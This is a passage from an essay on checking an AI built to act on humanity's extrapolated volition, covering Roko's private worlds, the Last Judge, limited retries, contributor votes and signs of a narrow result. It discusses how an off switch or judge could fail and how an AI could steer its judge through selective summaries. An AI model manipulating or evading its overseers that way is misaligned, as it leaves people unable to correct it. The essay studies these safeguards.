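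This would be very good for many minorities, since even a sect with 500 members could live exactly as it wished without persuading anyone else. But each world could be as narrow as its owner liked, and some would have other people in them. Roko expects most people to want a world full of other people, with themselves at the top of the hierarchy. An advocate could create people who consented to being at the bottom. Roko regards this as a kind of harm and sees no neat boundary between what to allow and what to forbid. If whole groups had their own worlds, children who grew up in them might never learn that there was anywhere else to go.

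Many people also care what happens in other people's worlds. Roko admits that they will haggle over this, but thinks such wishes matter less to them than having a place of their own. One of his suggestions is to let anyone who objects to something in another world give up some of their own resources to stop it. They would lose as much as the other person had used for it, so they would have a reason to negotiate first.

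Cederborg replies that people with modest needs could do a lot of damage this way. If 100 people have one unit of resources each, a majority of 55 could give up 45 units to wipe out the other 45 people's share. The majority would still have ten units, which might be all they needed. They could also use the threat to make the minority live as the majority demanded.

Roko also suggests hiding the worlds from one another, except for tests such as whether anyone is being tortured. Cederborg doubts that this would be enough. In his example, Bob wants an ethical AI to build his world, and by Bob's standards an ethical AI must punish heretics such as Steve. The rules forbid torture, so Bob's advocate designs a mind that Steve would regard as a version of himself. This mind agrees to exist and then suffers horribly for reasons internal to it, which breaks no rule. Roko answers that Bob's advocate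 should not even know that Steve exists, and that the AIs enforcing the rules could be as powerful as the advocates. Cederborg thinks it would be safer not to build AIs that want to hurt anyone than to rely on rules to stop them.

Even perfect enforcement would leave some people dissatisfied. Someone who thinks that farming animals is a terrible crime will still object to it when it happens in a world she can't see. A missionary who wants to save every soul can't do it from a world of his own, and the people he wants to save may have chosen their worlds to avoid people like him.

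## Checking the result without imposing the checker's values

Somebody has to decide whether to let the AI act on what humanity supposedly wants. Launching it unchecked would be risky. Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. But a person who can reject results may keep rejecting them until one matches their own values, and then everyone else's extrapolated wishes would hardly matter.

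Suppose Arbital's ancient Greeks build CEV instead of asking for glorious deaths in battle. If they look at the result before running it, they will see a future without glorious deaths and may reject it in horror. If they honourably refuse to look, they may miss a fault they could easily have spotted, and the AI may turn their world into paperclips.

### The American of 1800

Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, while other white Americans would be horrified that federal law had forced this on every state. He thinks marriages between black and white people would disgust even most abolitionists, who might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to them. *The Matrix* and the dancers on MTV would shock them further. He is certain that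 something about a good future would horrify people today, because morals will go on improving. For example, humanity might abandon private property.

So horror is weak evidence against a result, but still some evidence, because bad futures are horrifying too. A German of 1900 who saw the Germany of 1942 would have been right to be appalled. The visitor from 1800 might also be wrong about marriage but right about some of the television. A judge who can only accept or reject a whole future can't separate the mistaken objection from the sound one.

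### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's main safeguard is a person he calls the Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge looks at the extrapolated outcome and answers only yes or no. If the answer is no, the programmers may shut the AI down, but they may not keep adjusting it to get an answer they like, because he thinks that would amount to taking over the world.

If the judge explained a rejection, the explanation would help the programmers steer the result. Arbital therefore suggests that the programmers should learn only the judge's answer, and mentions putting the judge, a volunteer, in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, meaning rejection. That would keep the judge's reasons secret, but it would also give the judge a strong motive to approve the result, because rejecting it would mean dying.

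The questions may also be too hard for one person. In Yudkowsky's example, extrapolated humanity has decided to let infants go their own way and become something their parents can't recognise. The judge sees the weeping parents, reads wise-sounding philosophy that justifies their loss, and has to decide whether this is a reason to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this outcome, but he says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't answer all ten correctly.

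He would also prefer that some people not look at the result. If careful al-Qaeda programmers built a CEV, he would want them to keep imagining that Islam triumphs, because they might be tempted to meddle if they found out that everyone becomes an atheist. They would presumably want him not to look either, and then nobody would notice a real fault.

Thomas Cederborg's *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes several ways an off switch could fail. It might have a technical fault. Reckless people might remove it because they are sure their plan is right. Sensible people might disable it after it had stopped several launches, if they decided that it was probably broken and that a rival team was about to launch something worse. Yudkowsky's claim that humanity is no worse off if the programmers stop before the launch is true only when there is no such rival.

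Cederborg mainly considers a judge who is extrapolated too. This should help with hard questions, since the judge would know more and think better. But suppose the builders try to extrapolate a man called Steve and misunderstand what a human mind is. They get something that resembles Steve, knows that it isn't human, and therefore feels it has no right to block a human project. It approves the launch of an AI that will hurt Steve. The real Steve doesn't object either, because he never noticed the mistake.

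The builders might try to prevent this by requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the method that produced him. Cederborg points out that this requirement would favour judges who can't see the method's flaws. If a faulty assumption in the method had also shaped the result they were checking, they would miss it there too.

The story about Steve is contrived, but its general point is convincing, because a check is of little use if it shares the faults of what it checks. An ordinary human judge avoids those faults but may be too ignorant to understand the result. Cederborg doesn't oppose having a judge, but compares it to a seatbelt, which is useful to a sane driver and very dangerous to one who thinks it makes crashes harmless.

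### Three tries

If the first result were terrible, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try again with a different starting point. He would allow about three tries in all, to limit the gerrymandering he warned against.

He measures their influence in bits. A choice between two options is one bit, and a choice among *n* options is at most log₂ *n* bits. Three tries give log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, while the sixteen tries he warns against would give 4. If the programmers may also reject all three results, there are four possible endings, which raises the 1.6 bits to 2. Picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits, so a programmer couldn't use three tries to make himself emperor unless he had designed the options with that in mind.

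But a choice among only a few options can still matter enormously, because bits measure how finely someone can choose, not how much the options differ. If one of the three results made the whole world Muslim and the other two made it secular, 1.6 bits would be enough to decide humanity's religion.

Arbital gives another reason to keep the number of tries small. If a project needed a dozen, the one that finally passed would probably still have flaws that the check had missed.

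An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each result has a 10 percent chance of favouring the judge's own group, and half of all teams are competent. A competent team's results are sound 50 percent of the time, obviously flawed 45 percent and subtly flawed 5 percent. An incompetent team's are sound 1 percent of the time, obviously flawed 94 percent and subtly flawed 5 percent. The judge catches every obvious flaw and misses every subtle one.

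| Tries | Chance that at least one result favours the judge's group | Chance of a hidden flaw if only the last try passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16% |
| 3 | 27% | 33% |
| 12 | 72% | 83% |

The last column rises because a long run of failures suggests the team is incompetent, and most of the results an incompetent team gets past the judge are subtly flawed. This is also why Yudkowsky wants the programmers to rethink their whole strategy after one failure. Three tries still aren't safe on these numbers, so the limit reduces both problems without removing either.

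### A vote by the contributors

Arbital proposes a longer procedure for the case in which 90 percent of extrapolated humanity would allow people to create artificial people and hurt them. The procedure has these steps:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive. It deletes any worry they have about being checked, so that the check can't influence what they want.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, and weights them by how much they contributed. They vote yes or no on everyone's result but can't change it.
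3. If they vote yes, the AI acts on everyone's result.
4. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out whatever would act without concern for others if it had unchecked power.
5. The contributors vote yes or no on this fallback.
6. If they vote yes, the AI acts on the fallback. Otherwise it shuts down safely, and the builders think again.

The contributors have to decide whether a result is too horrible to allow. They aren't supposed to reject a tolerable result just because they expect to prefer the fallback, so the AI removes such calculations from their extrapolated minds.

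This gives the contributors much less power than extrapolating only the builders would. Their influence is again at most 1.6 bits, because there are three possible endings. But they are still a narrow group, and somebody has to decide what counts as a contribution. If money counts, a funder who paid for half the project could get about half the vote. Arbital also suggests measuring what people did against what they could have done, which would help a poor volunteer but would be much harder to measure.

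What the contributors find horrible depends on their values. Greek contributors might have found a future without glory too horrible to allow. Extrapolation should reduce this problem, since Greeks who knew more might no longer want anyone to die in battle. If extrapolation didn't change this, their vote would reintroduce Greek values, and no one else would get a vote on whether the Greeks were being reasonable. Cederborg's warning about extrapolated judges also applies, because the same method would produce both the result and the people voting on it.

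### Whether the fallback is consistent

Suppose Alice is left out of the fallback. She could complain that the builders are acting unilaterally to exclude people for being unilateral. Arbital replies that this is poetic justice. If Alice thinks it is fine to ignore others when you have the power, she cannot complain when the builders ignore her. If she thinks it is wrong, she should not want the AI to include the part of her that would ignore others.

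This is a good answer to Alice, but it doesn't show that the builders are following their own principle. To follow it, they must exclude her ruthless wishes from the decision while still caring what happens to her. They have also tried including everyone first, which a ruthless person would not have done. So excluding her wishes seems consistent with their principle as long as the outcome still protects her.

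This filter, like the one Yudkowsky had proposed earlier, can drop part of a person's extrapolation and keep the rest. If Fred would become a tyrant in 30 percent of his possible futures, the other 70 percent still count.

However, Arbital doesn't apply the filter to the contributors who vote. The votes of any contributors who would be tyrants with unchecked power still count in full. Applying the filter to contributors as well would be an easy improvement, and they could hardly object to it by their own standards.

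### How much group loyalty it would remove

The filter would remove very little ordinary group loyalty, since most patriots have some concern for foreigners. Suppose that of 100 extrapolated people, 30 care nothing about outsiders, 60 give an outsider a tenth of the weight they give a compatriot, and 10 treat everyone equally. The filter removes the first 30, which raises the share of the middle group from 60 percent to 86 percent. The fallback would be less cruel than the first result, but it might be at least as nationalistic.

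The inquisitor who tortures heretics to save their souls could also pass the filter. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers a 51 percent majority who would mildly like the other 49 percent to be hurt. The filter would stop those who cared nothing for their victims, but it might let through those who cared a little and still wanted to hurt them.

The hardest problem is deciding who counts as "others". The 90 percent in Arbital's case care about their own rights and may well care about one another's. If concern for other humans is enough, they all pass the test, and the fallback fails in the case it was designed for. If the test also requires concern for artificial people, they fail, but then the builders have already decided that artificial people matter. Similarly, a test that required concern for animals might exclude most of humanity, possibly including the builders,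 who left animals out of the extrapolation base.

### Signs of a narrow result

The Last Judge and the contributors both need a way to tell a narrow result from moral progress that shocks them. One sign is whether the change in values rests on corrected facts. Arbital gives three good reasons for people's morals to change: learning new facts, considering more arguments and understanding themselves better. It doesn't simply adopt whatever people would believe in a thousand years, because by then they might have accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss while trying to improve their brains.

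A judge could ask the AI which fact changed people's minds, and whether they would change back without it. Much of the disgust at interracial marriage in 1800 depended on false beliefs about black people, so losing that disgust after learning the truth would look like progress. This test is fairly trustworthy when the judge can check the fact independently. It is less trustworthy when an argument changed people's minds, since each of Armstrong's seven versions had an argument for becoming the next. The test also can't detect a narrow result that involves no mistakes, such as a nation still putting itself first despite knowing all about foreigners.

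Another sign is whether the people a result would harm could accept the reasons for it. This resembles Cederborg's rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, which ignores a hostile preference about Steve unless Steve approves of counting it. It is probably the best test for tribal values, because hostility to a group is very hard to justify to its members. But slaveholders lost something when slavery ended, and most of them did not accept the reasons. The judge therefore has to distinguish people who lose control of their own lives from people who lose control of other people's lives. Acceptance can also be misleading if the AI is very persuasive, or if it has created people who will accept anything.

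A judge could also ask whether the result stays the same when the extrapolation base changes. The AI might repeat the extrapolation, leaving out each country, religion and age group in turn. If leaving out one small group reversed the result, that group might have had too much influence. The judge should see only the main result and how often it recurred, so that the judge can't choose among alternative futures.

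Leaving out one group at a time to see whether the result reverses would be good at revealing that the programmers or one country had dominated it. It wouldn't reveal a prejudice or taste that people everywhere share, because removing any one group would leave it in place. The test could also raise a false alarm, since a persecuted minority's own strong objections may be all that protects it, and leaving that minority out could reverse a good result. A reversal is therefore a reason to examine the result more closely, not to reject it.

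The judge could also review the result with the names removed. If a plan to give one nation authority over the others seems reasonable only when the judge knows which nation it is, the plan is probably tribal. This test takes little effort and is often useful, but it is easy to get around, because a plan can favor a group by describing it, as in "those who keep the true faith", without naming it.

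None of this helps much with a trivial future arranged around mass entertainment. Such a future could rest on true beliefs, harm nobody, and remain the result after almost any change in whose values are extrapolated. The best warning sign is probably how much the result rules out. A judge could be fairly relaxed if people could turn off the entertainment and do something else, but should reject the result if the AI planned to rebuild the solar system around it.

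All these signs depend on what the AI tells the judge. In a 2026 essay for *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies rapid progress in AI, Stefan Torges describes a problem with showing people their own future choices. Suppose a man would become cynical if an AI predicted he would, and generous if it predicted that instead. Either prediction would come true, so by picking one the AI would be choosing for him. An AI might also know that the judge would approve a future after reading one honest summary of it and reject it after reading another. Torges thinks people should judge such help by the means it uses, not by the outcome. An audit could check some of this, but somebody would have to judge the audit too.

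### Leaving time for reflection

A judge who isn't sure might prefer to avoid a final answer, and Yudkowsky partly allows for this. His one piece of advice to humanity after a superintelligence arrives is "Take it sloooow." He guesses that people would want the AI to give civilisation emergency first aid and leave the rest to them. As they grew wiser, their ordinary votes would come closer to their volitions and could gradually take over.

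Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection". According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *Long reflection*, humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible with the universe. Proposals for its length range from centuries to millions of years. As *For A Deep Reflection* explains, Toby Ord, one of the philosophers who proposed it, doesn't mean this very literally, and AI could do much of the thinking far faster than people can. Torges is less optimistic, and argues in his essay that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". If so, people may have to live through some changes before anyone can know whether they would endorse them.

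Waiting is not neutral either. The EA Forum page notes the objection that making humanity safe would itself require irreversible decisions about space settlement, world government and changes to human minds, which people were hoping to postpone. *Is optimal reflection competitive with extinction risk* points out that people could also make changes that turn out to be almost impossible to reverse, without intending them to be permanent. Meanwhile, people would keep dying of diseases that the AI might have cured.

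There may also be very little time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI will by default progress too fast for long deliberation and slow trial and error. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* therefore suggests short first steps. The leading country could pause advanced AI development for a month and then decide whether it needed another. Representatives of every country could spend a month writing a constitution and, if they couldn't finish, adopt a temporary one for a year. A month is far easier to agree on than a century, and those deciding on each extension would know more than those who decided on the last.

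The essay also describes how the same process could go wrong. A world government might secure its power for 10 years, then use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. After ten rounds, it would have ruled for 10,230 years without ever planning to. A majority that expected to shrink would be tempted instead to end the reflection early, while it could still win.

Postponing the final decision therefore gives a lot of power to whoever makes the temporary decisions. A council that approved or rejected one new measure a month would make 36 yes-or-no decisions in three years, giving it up to 36 bits of influence. That compares with 1.6 bits for three tries at CEV, and is more than enough to pick one person out of eight billion. The council would be less dangerous if its membership changed often and its measures expired unless a wider group renewed them. It could also limit itself to steps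 that people could later undo. Curing malaria would leave almost every later choice open, but sending self-copying machines to other stars would probably settle a great deal permanently.
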